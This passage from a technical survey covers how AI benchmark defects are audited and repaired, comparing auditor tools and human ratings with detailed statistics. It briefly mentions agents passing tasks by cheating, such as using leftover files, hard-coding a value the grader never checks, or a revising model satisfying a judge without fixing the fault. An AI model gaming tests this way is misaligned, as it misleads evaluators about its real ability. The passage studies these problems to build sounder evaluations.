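Dropping an item requires no rewording, so it cannot introduce a new wording error. Wang and colleagues found that removing flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed the ranking of some models.

Part of such a rise may come from losing hard tasks. In SWE-bench Verified, Aggarwal and Hu's auditor flagged 13% of the tasks that annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, but 58% of those expected to take over an hour. Dropping every flagged task would remove 26 of the 45 longest ones. The benchmark would be fairer, but it would measure less of the work on which strong models differ most. Repairing a hard item is therefore often worth the extra effort if the defect can be fixed.

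Zhai and colleagues released a separate "uncertain" set of 689 questions that they could neither confirm nor repair. They labelled each with the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it. A developer who finds such items before release can similarly hold them back until the right reviewer is available.

Sometimes it is better to drop the whole benchmark rather than individual items. After auditing SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation to use it and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models.

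### Scores before and after repair

The repairs to ScienceAgentBench changed scores only a little. The benchmark has 102 tasks, so each task is worth about one percentage point. Moussa and colleagues first replaced only the instructions, which typically changed a system's score by one or two tasks.

| System | Measure | Original | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with self-debugging | Solved | 35.3% | 38.2% |
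| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Solved | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | Solved | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | Ran and saved output correctly | 89.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained on D3-Gym | Solved | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on a larger model's solutions | Solved | 8.5% | 8.2% |

The Qwen figures are three-run averages from the paper's main comparison of trained models. Adding the corrected reference programs and results usually changed the frontier systems' scores by at most about one further task.

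Moussa and colleagues conclude that the repairs reduced noise while largely preserving the benchmark's difficulty. The small shifts are consistent with that, but running the same agent twice would probably produce shifts of about the same size. A repair can lower a score, for instance by removing an undeserved pass, but such an effect can't be distinguished from chance in these totals. Comparing results on the 12 repaired tasks alone, over many runs, would be more informative.

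The effect was much larger in Humanity's Last Exam because far more items changed. In the first of two stages, Zhai and colleagues had outside experts judge the question, answer and explanation separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and a program compared their answers with the official one. Internal reviewers then kept 668 questions unchanged.

The second stage dealt with flawed questions in fields where experts can settle what is correct, such as mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two expert teams independently proposed repairs, working through the question, then the explanation, then the answer. Models could suggest further repairs, but internal experts chose the final version or combined proposals to make it. They had to preserve what the question was testing and change as little as possible. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

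One repair corrected an answer about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The official answer was "less than 1", on the grounds that different hardware routines give slightly different numbers. The revised answer is exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in exact arithmetic. If the question doesn't specify that it is about the theory, an engineer could still defend the old answer, and the item would also need a clearer instruction.

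After the repairs, average accuracy across eight models rose by 7–10 percentage points on the full exam and by 30–40 points on questions with an erroneous statement or answer. GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% on the questions whose statement or answer changed. Correct repairs should raise accuracy substantially, since a wrong key marks right answers as wrong, but any edit that moves a key towards the models' usual answer will also raise their scores. Because models had helped to identify suspicious answers and could propose replacements, the rise is not independent proof that the new answers are correct. The two independent expert repairs are the better safeguard because they do not depend on how models perform afterwards.

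### Repair loops

A developer could let a model keep editing until an item passes. Amiruddin, in *Benchmarking and Standardization of Evaluation Protocols*, presented such a design at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. It checks generated pairs of prompts and responses in nine layers:

1. the required data format;
2. a clear main point and a clear call to action;
3. categories that cover the subject without overlapping;
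4. agreement between numbers and evidence;
5. a safeguard for each risk;
6. factual accuracy;
7. tone suited to the audience;
8. novelty and freedom from contamination;
9. whether the recommended action is feasible.

When an item fails a layer, the judging model writes repair instructions that another program can carry out. The system revises or regenerates the item, retests it, and admits it only after it passes all nine layers. It also publishes each item's scores, repair history and judge version. Across six kinds of structured document, Amiruddin reports closer agreement with human raters and more stable differences between models than with no filter or a single pass.

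The loop selects items that pass the judge. That is useful where the judge is reliable, for example on data formats, but each new attempt gives the judge another chance to pass a faulty item by mistake. Suppose the judge wrongly passes a faulty item 5% of the time. If each new version were equally faulty and the judge's errors were independent, the chance of passing within ten attempts would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Good repair instructions should make later versions better than this calculation assumes, but they may also help the revising model satisfy the judge without removing the underlying fault.

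Several of the nine layers concern presentation, so an item could become neater without becoming a better test. Similarly, a loop aimed at ambiguity could remove it by deleting the difficult requirement. The developer can limit both effects by capping attempts and having a different model or a person do a final check that is hidden from the revising model. The saved repair history also helps, because an item that passed on its eighth attempt deserves more suspicion than one that passed on its first.

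### Approving and checking an edit

Tu and colleagues designed BenchGuard to give its findings and recommendations to an expert, and they warn that its confidence scores are not calibrated. They tested whether its findings matched known defects, so their results provide little evidence about whether the recommended repairs would work.

The BixBench item whose reference program silently drops samples KL3 and WL3 shows why the approval matters. A developer could mention the removal in the instruction, or delete that step from the program and recompute the answer. Deleting the step would make the reference answer wrong if the samples were contaminated, while mentioning the removal would write a mistake into the instruction if the program's author dropped them by accident. The developer may not be able to tell from the files why the samples were dropped, but the author might know. Experts can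 still approve a poor edit, as the format rule shows, so the developer should also test the repaired item.

The first test is to rerun the reference solution in a rebuilt environment, which catches broken paths and graders that still check for an old answer.

The next step is to run correct responses that differ from the reference. For the shop item, these would include a program that subtracts refunds by another method and one that prints 1200.0 instead of 1200.00. Without this step, a grader that rejects correct solutions can still look accurate. Moussa and colleagues asked a model to write graders for 50 tasks and compared the verdicts with those of human-written graders on 424 attempted solutions. When the model worked from only the instruction and the reference program, its graders agreed with the human-written ones 86% of the time but rejected every correct solution. Agreement was high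 only because most of the solutions were wrong. Their full method, which planned each grader first and also used data samples and the reference output, still rejected about a third of the correct solutions.

The developer also needs wrong responses that the grader must reject. An empty submission is the easiest, but near misses are more useful, such as a program that ignores refunds or one that gets only January right. Aggarwal and Hu's checks lacked such cases, which is why they didn't catch the test that accepts /tmp/pylint. Failed attempts from a pilot run are a good source if someone has confirmed that they are wrong and didn't fail because of the original defect.

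Finally, the auditor should examine the whole repaired item in a fresh session, without seeing the earlier finding, because the edit may have introduced a new defect. If this audit leads to another change, rerunning the saved correct and wrong responses takes little extra work.

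## Testing the auditor against confirmed defects

The most direct way to test an auditor is to run it on items whose defects people have confirmed and count how many it finds. The result depends on who confirmed the defects and why. Wang and colleagues give most weight to defects that a benchmark's maintainers fixed, because the maintainers had a practical reason to identify them correctly. They give less weight to lists of defects that researchers compile to test auditors and to reviewers' opinions of an auditor's findings.

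Someone also has to decide whether a finding describes the same problem as a known defect. A match is *exact* if one fix would resolve both, and *partial* if the finding identifies the right part of the item but not the actual problem. For the shop item, "the instruction doesn't mention refunds" would be an exact match, and "the instruction is vague about revenue" would probably be a partial one.

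### BenchGuard on two scientific benchmarks

Tu and colleagues tested five models as auditors on item files alone, without solvers' attempts. Their first list has 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's authors confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6 matched 10 of these exactly, the other four matched 7 each, and together the five matched 11.

The second list comes from BixBench. Domain experts re-reviewed 50 tasks without using BenchGuard and revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues.

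| Auditor | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial matches | Findings on all 50 tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 (54.2%) | 19 (79.2%) | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 (50.0%) | 21 (87.5%) | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 (45.8%) | 23 (95.8%) | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (37.5%) | 14 (58.3%) | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 (33.3%) | 14 (58.3%) | 58 | $3.64 |
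| All five together | 20 (83.3%) | 23 (95.8%) | 383 | $14.38 |

The best single model exactly identified just over half of the 24 known issues. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the cheapest model, ranked first when partial matches were counted, but that may be weak evidence of skill. It classified 78 of its 114 findings as missing details in the instruction, and 21 of the known issues are of that kind. A model that reports missing details on most tasks will often partially match a real omission.

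Results also depend on how the model runs. When Tu and colleagues gave BenchGuard's method to coding agents that open the files themselves, Codex exactly matched 20 of the 24 BixBench issues, as many as the five models combined, while Claude Code matched 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code matched ten of 12 and Codex seven, so the best auditor for one benchmark may not be the best for another.

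### Requiring auditors to agree

Recall is 83.3% when an issue counts as found if any of the five models matched it. To get that recall, a developer has to read all 383 findings, including duplicates. The audit costs under $15 and takes less than 12 minutes, so reading the findings is more work than running it. Acting only on problems that several models report would reduce the reading, but it also lowers recall.

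| Models that must match the issue | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 20 (83.3%) | 23 (95.8%) |
| At least two | 15 (62.5%) | 23 (95.8%) |
| At least three | 11 (45.8%) | 21 (87.5%) |

A majority of the five models exactly identifies fewer issues than Opus does alone, but it finds 21 of 24 when partial matches count. The models tend to flag the same place but describe the problem differently. This kind of agreement is enough to send an item for human review, but too vague to choose a repair.

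A developer who accepts lower recall wants higher precision in return. Tu and colleagues report that a majority rule leaves fewer findings to read, but they don't report its precision, so this benefit is unmeasured. The rule can also discard a serious defect. When the models could also see solvers' programs, only Opus identified contaminated test data in one ScienceAgentBench task, a defect that the benchmark's authors confirmed.

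### Auto Benchmark Audit and the maintainers' fix

On the same BixBench list, also with Opus 4.6, Auto Benchmark Audit matched 15 issues exactly and BenchGuard matched 13. Both matched 10 on ScienceAgentBench. A difference of two issues is too small to rank the tools.

Terminal-Bench 2 can also be used to test the auditor, because its maintainers had proposed fixes for 22 tasks. Wang and colleagues extracted 21 issues from 18 of these tasks. Their audit, which used records of solvers' attempts, matched 14 issues exactly (67%) and another three partially, for a total of 17 (81%). The four it missed included a test that rejected valid software builds because they used cmake instead of make, and a set of leftover files that let solvers cheat.

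Three details of the scoring favour the auditor:

- Wang and colleagues left out four repaired tasks because the changes concerned resources or the reference solution. The audit had found nothing relevant in any of them. Buchanan and colleagues classify all four as environment issues or task drift, which can make a score wrong. Counting each as one missed issue would lower exact recall to 14 of 25, or 56%.
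- One of the 21 issues, a test that downloads files from GitHub while it runs, was not part of the maintainers' fix. The audit matched it.
- An issue could count as a partial match even if the auditor noticed the problem but filed no finding. Automatic triage would act only on filed findings.

Of the audit's 24 findings on the repaired tasks, 58% matched an issue exactly and 71% at least partially. The audit also flagged 11 tasks that the fix did not cover, seven of them for major issues. Reviewers checked the 11 findings on those seven tasks and confirmed eight exactly and one partially. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that comparing the findings only with the fix understates the audit's precision.

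However, the maintainers' final release, Terminal-Bench 2.1, changed 28 tasks but none of those seven. The maintainers may not have known about the findings, or may have thought the faults too small to fix. The 28 include six tasks beyond the original 22, and the audit had flagged only one of the six, gpt2-codegolf. Four of the other five involved task drift, which may not have been visible at the time of the audit.

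### Checking findings by hand

In its largest run, Auto Benchmark Audit examined the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and flagged a major issue in 25.7% of them. The share of tasks with real major defects could be higher or lower.

To estimate precision, reviewers checked 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks. They confirmed 73% exactly, or 91% counting partial matches. (An appendix gives the sample size as 54, but no whole number of findings out of 54 rounds to 73%.) They also checked 30 minor findings and confirmed 63% exactly. They confirmed 92% exactly in a separate sample of 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had also seen solvers' attempts.

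One confirmed finding concerns a question in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images. The question asks what kind of building a painting was made for. The official answer is a royal palace, but the painting is a fresco that Fra Angelico made for a convent in Florence. The reviewers only partially accepted another finding, about a Toolathlon task that asks for three researchers' names. The grader loosely checks two of the names and doesn't check the third.

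The 12 benchmarks used to measure the auditor's 73% precision include none from medicine or AI safety, where it flagged more than 40% of tasks. Those two fields contribute over a third of all flagged tasks, so multiplying the 25.7% flag rate by 73% does not give a reliable estimate of the true defect rate.

Some benchmarks have flag rates that need their own explanation, such as PrefCleanBench, where the auditor reported major issues in 115 of the 116 tasks. A rate that high suggests one shared cause, which could be a real fault in the common grader or a misunderstanding that the auditor repeated on every task. An expert could probably settle most of those flags by checking a few. Until then, they are much weaker evidence than 115 independent findings.

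### The uncertainty from small samples

The table below gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published counts using Wilson's method. Each interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the observed rate because of sampling chance.

| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in BenchGuard, exact recall on BixBench | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Five models together, exact recall on BixBench | 20 of 24 | 83% | 64–93% |
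| Auto Benchmark Audit, exact recall on the maintainers' fix | 14 of 21 | 67% | 45–83% |
| Major findings from files alone, confirmed exactly | 41 of 56 | 73% | 60–83% |
| The same findings, confirmed at least partially | 51 of 56 | 91% | 81–96% |
| Major findings on SWE-bench Verified, confirmed exactly | 23 of 25 | 92% | 75–98% |

The intervals for 73% and 92% overlap, so the higher figure may be partly due to chance. It also comes from a single coding benchmark, so it is weak evidence that solvers' attempts improve precision. The difference between the best and worst single models on BixBench (13 issues versus eight) could also be due to chance.

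A developer would need about 300 reviewed findings to estimate a precision near 73% to within five percentage points either way. Even the intervals above are somewhat too narrow, because they treat every issue as independent although several come from the same task. They also don't account for mistakes in the list of defects.

### Real defects missing from the list

When an auditor reports a real defect that nobody had listed, the comparison counts the finding as wrong. This happened with the dropped samples KL3 and WL3 in BixBench, where five apparently sound findings, one from each model, counted against the auditors.

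To see how common this was, Tu and colleagues sorted all 272 findings that matched none of the experts' revisions.

| Type of unmatched finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Objection to the grading, with no demonstrated effect on a score | 112 |
| Dispute over a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the environment already provides | 44 |
| Valid clarification that doesn't affect the score | 44 |
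| Probable contradiction that changes the answer | 24 |

The last 24 findings reduce to five problems, so nearly every model must have reported nearly every one. Besides the dropped samples, they are:

- a question about the jackdaw with an answer that seems to belong to the zebra finch;
- a grader that strips the minus sign from numbers;
- an accepted range with its limits reversed; and
- a reference program that omits a statistical filter the question asks for.

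All five are in tasks that the experts had re-reviewed and left unchanged. Tu and colleagues call them possible defects because nobody outside the team has confirmed them.

The incomplete list therefore understates precision, but only modestly. Across the five models, 111 of the 383 findings at least partially matched an expert revision. Adding the 24 probable contradictions raises the total to 135, or 35%. Adding the clarifications as well would raise it to 47%, but a clarification that cannot affect a score does not count as a defect here. Most of the unmatched findings were weak complaints.

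The published precision figures are higher because they cover only tasks with known defects. Opus made 31 findings on the 17 revised tasks, and 21 of them (68%) matched a revision at least partially. It made another 35 on the 33 unchanged tasks. Of all 66 findings, 32% matched, or 39% counting the five probable contradictions. These lower figures are more realistic for a developer auditing a new benchmark, who doesn't know which tasks are defective. But they include findings of every severity, so they are not comparable with the 73% for Auto Benchmark Audit's major findings.

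A list of confirmed defects can also contain entries that are not defects. One of the 24 BixBench issues is the arguably unnecessary format rule for the treeness question, which no model matched exactly. Without it, the five models together would have matched 20 of 23 issues, or 87%.

### Lists that auditors helped to compile

BenchGuard's own audits found the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, which the authors then confirmed. BenchGuard therefore finds real defects, but its recall cannot be measured against this list, because the list leaves out any defect the audits missed. If the benchmark had 30 defects, an auditor that found only the 12 on the list would score 100%, although its true recall would be 40%.

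Auto Benchmark Audit's result on the same list is a little more informative, because a different tool, BenchGuard, compiled the list. But Opus 4.6 was one of BenchGuard's auditors, and Wang and colleagues also used it for the comparison, so defects that Opus tends to overlook may be missing from both the list and the new findings.

The Terminal-Bench list has a milder version of the problem. Wang and colleagues point out that the maintainers prepared their fix without seeing Auto Benchmark Audit's findings. However, Buchanan and colleagues had used their own language-model workflow to find some of the defects and draft repairs. In the release note for version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) credits users with many of the fixes, and earlier work by the company Z.AI contributed to 11 of the 28. The list therefore mixes defects that people ran into with defects that models found. It probably under-represents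 defects that models tend to miss, which would make a model's recall look too high.

Buchanan and colleagues measured their workflow against the final release and found a recall of 71.4% (20 of the 28 repaired tasks) and a precision of 57.1% (20 of 35 flags). They call this retrospective agreement because the workflow had helped to produce the release.

BixBench gives a fairer estimate of recall because the experts revised it without using BenchGuard. However, Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, employs some of BenchGuard's developers, so the benchmark isn't fully independent of the tool.

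### A model as the judge of matches

Matching hundreds of findings to known issues by hand is slow, so Tu and colleagues used Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was also one of the five auditors. They instructed the model to favour matches in doubtful cases, choosing "exact" over "partial" if the root cause is the same, and "partial" over "unrelated".

Tu and colleagues repeated the judging with two other models. Together, the five auditors exactly matched 20 BixBench issues with Gemini as the judge, 19 with GPT-5.4 and 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The headline recall of 83% would have been 71% with Sonnet as the judge. Including partial matches, the count was 23 or 24 with every judge.

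Members of the team also checked every exact match behind the headline figure and found none wrong. That suggests Sonnet was too strict, though outside experts would have been more independent. Wang and colleagues used the same judge and instructions for their BixBench and ScienceAgentBench comparisons, so any leniency should affect both tools similarly.

Sometimes people disagree about what the known defect is. In the Terminal-Bench task query-optimize, solvers rewrite a slow database query. According to Terminal-Bench, the defect is that the instruction specifies one dialect of the query language and the tests require another. Both Wang and colleagues and Buchanan and colleagues instead describe an unstated rule against changing the database file. The task may have had both defects. Wang and colleagues recorded only the rule about the file and scored the task as a miss, and they would have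 given the same score to an auditor that reported the dialect conflict.

### Reviewing the unflagged items too

A more reliable test is to choose items at random and have people review all of them, whether or not the auditor flagged them. Buchanan and colleagues did this with 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection of hard tasks from many existing benchmarks. Their workflow flagged 14 tasks, and the Harbor team's manual review confirmed that 12 of them were defective, a precision of 86% (95% interval 60–96%).

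The review also found three defects that the workflow had missed: a wrong reference answer in a biology benchmark, a grader whose verdict varied between runs, and a question with two plausible correct answers. If these were in three different unflagged tasks and there were no other missed defects, the workflow caught 12 of 15 defective tasks (80% recall) and wrongly flagged two of 19 sound ones (an 11% false positive rate). These rates are based on only 34 tasks.

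The workflow also missed two bugs in shared grading code, one of which made a grader run the solver's program twice. The bugs affected 13 tasks, including some that the workflow had flagged for other reasons. Those flagged tasks count as successes for the workflow, although it missed the bugs in their grading code.

The announcement of the finished collection, Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, reports a much less favourable result on more tasks. The developers began with 1,311 tasks that leading agents solved in at most six of 18 attempts. A Gemini 3 Flash auditor examined each task's files and all 18 attempts, and let 307 through. Human reviewers then rejected roughly a third of the candidates as broken. In one of these, a solver could pass by hard-coding a value, because the grader never checked that the computation had run.

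Broken tasks were unusually common in this pool, because an unsolvable task looks the same as a very hard one. In an ordinary benchmark, the share of bad items among those an auditor passes should be lower. Before using their auditor, Gemini, the developers had compared it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 74 tasks. The two models gave the same verdict on 89% of them, and Gemini never accepted a task that Opus rejected. This agreement did not indicate how many broken tasks the auditor would pass.

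## Testing the auditor against human raters on coding tasks

A list of confirmed defects contains no sound items, so it can't be used to measure how often an auditor flags sound items by mistake. That requires people to rate every item in a set. OpenAI organised such ratings for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which an agent changes the code of an open-source Python project to resolve a reported problem, called an issue. The instruction is the issue's original text, and the tests come from the code change that resolved it. Several teams have since tested auditors against these ratings. Their results differ widely, partly because each team converted the ratings into labels differently.

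### Three ratings for each task

For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 Python developers rated 1,699 tasks, with three developers rating each task. They judged, on two scales from 0 to 3, whether the issue was underspecified and whether the tests might reject valid solutions. A rating of 0 or 1 meant no fault or a minor one, and a rating of 2 or 3 meant the task should be removed. The developers did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had to pass a test on tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled.

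One task that fails both standards comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The person who filed the issue points out that the code ignores an option called `copy` and asks whether this is intended. The tests require a deprecation warning in the exact words the project's developers agreed on in a discussion the agent cannot see.

For each question, OpenAI took the worst of the three ratings, so one severe rating was enough to remove a task. This rule flagged 38.3% of the issues as underspecified and 61.1% of the tasks as having tests that might reject valid solutions. The filter removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI calls the filter "likely to be overzealous". Such strictness is sensible for building a clean benchmark when there are tasks to spare, but it means that removal is not reliable evidence that a task is defective.

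### Faults that passed all three raters

The tasks that survived were not all sound either. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. A further team rechecked every reported fault. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

- tests that demand one particular implementation (35.5%);
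- tests for functions that the issue never requested (18.8%); and
- other faults (5.1%).

In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A correct solution that uses any other name fails before the tests run. In another task, from the algebra library SymPy, the original code change fixed three issues, but the task describes only one.

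The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. No rater had given any of them a severe rating in 2024, so an auditor that flagged all 82 would get 82 false positives when tested against the original ratings. The true number of faulty tasks may be higher, because OpenAI did not review the other 362. The 59.4% can't be applied to those 362, because OpenAI chose to review tasks that a strong model struggled with.

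### Precise flags, low recall

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, collected 32,079 coding tasks for training agents. To choose an automatic filter for unclear issues, they compared prompts, models and voting rules on OpenAI's 1,699 rated tasks, using the worst of each task's three ratings as the correct label. The table shows some of their results.

| Set-up | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
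|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt based on OpenAI's rating instructions | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| Same prompt with extra advice, written by GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Same prompt with the reference solution and tests | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 as auditor | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 as auditor | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro as auditor | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Average score of three models | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
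| Consensus of three models | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.06 |

Badertdinov and colleagues don't state whether precision and recall refer to the underspecified issues or to the clear ones, but the accuracy settles it. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and precision *p*, the auditor misses (1 − *r*)*b* of all items and wrongly flags *rb*(1 − *p*)/*p*. These are its only errors, so

1 − accuracy = *b*(1 − 2*r* + *r*/*p*).

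The first row gives 0.32 = 0.84*b*, so *b* is 38%. That matches OpenAI's share of underspecified issues; the other 62% are clear. Nearly all the other rows give 38–39%. Gemini 3 Pro's row gives 45%, so Badertdinov and colleagues may have scored it on a different set of tasks, and its precision of 0.92 should be treated with some caution.

Most of the flags were right, but the auditors missed at least 60% of the underspecified issues. The best set-up was correct on 69% of issues, while an auditor that never flagged anything would be correct on about 62%. When the auditor was given the reference solution and tests, removing the issues it flagged would reduce the share of underspecified issues only from 38% to 36%. This set-up's high precision would make it useful for dropping items automatically, but it would be almost no help in deciding which items to keep.

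Badertdinov and colleagues chose this prompt for their pipeline because they valued precision. They ran it on three models and kept a task only if none of them flagged it. The "consensus" row in the table must describe the opposite rule, under which a task counts as underspecified only if all three models flag it, because recall could not otherwise be as low as 0.06. Since a single flag is enough to remove a task, the pipeline's recall and false positive rate must each be at least as high as the highest among the three models.

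They don't report either figure for the pipeline. Its filter removed 20% of the collected tasks, some of them possibly for sensitive content. One model with the same prompt would flag about 5% of OpenAI's rated tasks. The two sets of tasks differ, but the gap suggests that the pipeline's rule is much stricter than any rule in the comparison.

### How three ratings become one label

Low recall could mean that the auditors missed obvious faults, or that many of the labels were debatable. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among OpenAI's raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.24 for ratings of issue clarity (0.21 elsewhere in the paper) and 0.41 for ratings of the tests.

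Their own attempt produced no better agreement. Seven software-engineering researchers spent seven weeks and about 882 hours rating 840 tasks from another collection, SWE-Gym, with two people rating each task. They met regularly to settle disputes, but weekly agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.24 to 0.46 for issues and from −0.01 to 0.39 for tests. Agreement on tests was lowest in a week when the raters did not know the project well. It was a tool for translating database queries.

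*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) kept only the tasks that OpenAI's raters had rated unanimously, so its counts show how many tasks the raters agreed on. Combined with OpenAI's percentages, these counts give approximately the following split.

| Severe ratings | Issue underspecified | Tests may reject valid solutions |
|---|---|---|
| From all three raters | 61 (4%) | 321 (19%) |
| From one or two raters | 589 (35%) | 718 (42%) |
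| From no rater | 1,049 (62%) | 660 (39%) |

At least one rater disagreed with the label for over 90% of the issues that OpenAI's rule classes as underspecified. On average, two developers who rated the same task gave the same verdict on the issue 77% of the time and on the tests 72% of the time. An auditor that judged exactly like another of these developers would agree with any one of them no more often than that, on average.

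The choice of label can greatly change how good an auditor appears. Suppose an auditor flags 80% of the issues that all three raters considered underspecified, 20% of the disputed ones, and 2% of those that no rater objected to. These flag rates are invented, but the group sizes are real.

| | Worst of three ratings | Unanimous tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks scored | 1,699 | 1,110 |
| Base rate | 38% | 5.5% |
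| Precision | 89% (167 of 188) | 70% (49 of 70) |
| Recall | 26% (167 of 650) | 80% (49 of 61) |
| Accuracy | 70% | 97% |

Both columns use the same auditor and the same flags. Under the worst-rating rule, every disputed issue counts as defective, so the auditor seems to miss most defects but is rarely wrong when it flags one. Keeping only unanimous tasks removes the hard cases, which raises accuracy and recall but lowers precision, because few defective issues remain. The low recall in *SWE-rebench V2* may come largely from issues that most raters considered clear enough.

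A developer with several ratings per item can avoid the problem by reporting the auditor's flag rate separately for each group. The flag rate on disputed items matters most for triage, because a new benchmark will contain such items and nobody will have labeled them.

### SPICE and the majority vote

Oliva and colleagues built an auditor, also called SPICE, to replace this kind of rating. It judges each issue and each set of tests three times and takes the most common verdict. Its prompt for issues draws on the reasons OpenAI's raters gave. For tests, it uses the coding assistant Aider to find the relevant parts of the project. Labelling 1,000 tasks this way costs about $5, whereas they estimate that having four experienced engineers label each one would cost $100,000 in total.

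Oliva and colleagues tested SPICE on 110 tasks, using the majority verdict of OpenAI's raters as the label. The best models reached 87.3% accuracy on issues and 68.5% on tests. They report no precision or recall. The split of ratings and the values of alpha together imply that a majority of raters objected to only about 12–14% of the 1,699 issues. If the 110 tasks were similar, an auditor that approved every issue would also be right about 87% of the time. Approving everything would give about 62% accuracy on tests, so SPICE did somewhat better there.

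Oliva and colleagues also had reviewers read SPICE's verdicts and explanations for 48 tasks. The reviewers accepted 93.5% of the verdicts on issues and 60% of those on tests. Seeing each verdict before forming their own probably made them more likely to agree, so 60% is a poor result for tests. SPICE tended to be too strict, sometimes rejecting simple but valid tests. Oliva and colleagues consider SPICE's verdicts on issues reliable but recommend human review of those on tests.

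SPICE's prompt for issues did much worse under the worst-rating rule, where Badertdinov and colleagues measured a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 0.34. They ran it as a single prompt in their own set-up, so the labelling rule was not the only difference. Still, neither result supports acting on SPICE's verdicts without a person checking them.

### Learning the raters' standard

*Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* presents ExLabel, an auditor that learns from past human ratings. For each rated task in turn, a model predicts the label, compares its prediction with the human label, and writes a short lesson about what it got right or wrong. It then adds the lesson to a collection, or revises or deletes an older one. For a new task, ExLabel retrieves the ten lessons from the most similar tasks, picks the three most useful, and gives them to the model along with the task.

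The comparison used only tasks on which all raters agreed, and tested each method with three models. The table shows the results on the Python tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, in percent. The counts follow from the published F1 scores and false positive rates.

| Method | F1, issues | Underspecified issues flagged (of 18) | Clear issues flagged (of 282) | F1, tests | Inadequate tests flagged (of 56) | Adequate tests flagged (of 109) |
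|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExLabel | 61.1 | 11 | 7 (2.5%) | 79.4 | 52 | 23 (21.1%) |
| SPICE | 30.8 | 18 | 81 (28.7%) | 75.8 | 50 | 26 (23.9%) |
| Plain prompting | 45.5 | 10 | 16 (5.7%) | 12.7 | 4 | 3 (2.8%) |
| Codex | 52.6 | 10 | 10 (3.6%) | 43.6 | 17 | 5 (4.6%) |
| Claude Code | 47.6 | 10 | 14 (5.0%) | 30.6 | 11 | 5 (4.6%) |

ExLabel had the highest F1 here and in every other combination of model, language set and question. But only 18 of the 300 issues were underspecified, so the scores depend on a few tasks. ExLabel flagged one more underspecified issue than Codex did, and three fewer clear ones. ExLabel's recall was 61%, with a 95% interval of 39–80%.

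F1 also doesn't show the tradeoff between missed defects and review work, which matters for triage. SPICE has the lowest F1 on issues, yet it caught all 18 underspecified ones. A developer with enough reviewers might prefer SPICE, since they would have to read the 99 issues it flagged but could probably skip the other 201. ExLabel would give them only 18 issues to read but would miss seven defects.

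The lessons helped ExLabel find inadequate tests. With the same model, plain prompting caught four of the 56 inadequate tests and ExLabel caught 52. One task is to deprecate length_is, a feature of the web framework Django, and the test checks the exact wording of the new warning. The human raters considered the test inadequate because the issue doesn't give the wording. Codex and Claude Code found other tests in the project that check exact warnings, so they treated the wording as intended. ExLabel retrieved a lesson about tests that reject reasonable alternatives and flagged the task.

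The coding agents applied a more lenient standard than the raters did, though they had not overlooked anything in the code. The lessons corrected this leniency, which suggests that rated items may improve an auditor more than access to more files does. But ExLabel needed many rated items, and its lessons about tests came from 2,059 rated tasks in eight programming languages.

Before the comparison, two of ExLabel's developers removed 148 tasks, mostly because their tests demanded an error message that the issue never stated. All three raters had considered these tests adequate, but the developers regarded those labels as mistakes under OpenAI's own criteria, and they may well be right. The removed tasks made up about 22% of those unanimously rated adequate, and they were the ones where the raters had contradicted ExLabel's lesson. If they had been kept, an auditor that flags tests for demanding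 unstated messages would have had more false positives.

In seven other programming languages, 4.5% of the issues were underspecified. ExLabel with the same model flagged nine of these 26 issues, along with 32 clear ones. Nearly four in five flags were wrong, even though it flagged only 5.9% of the clear issues.

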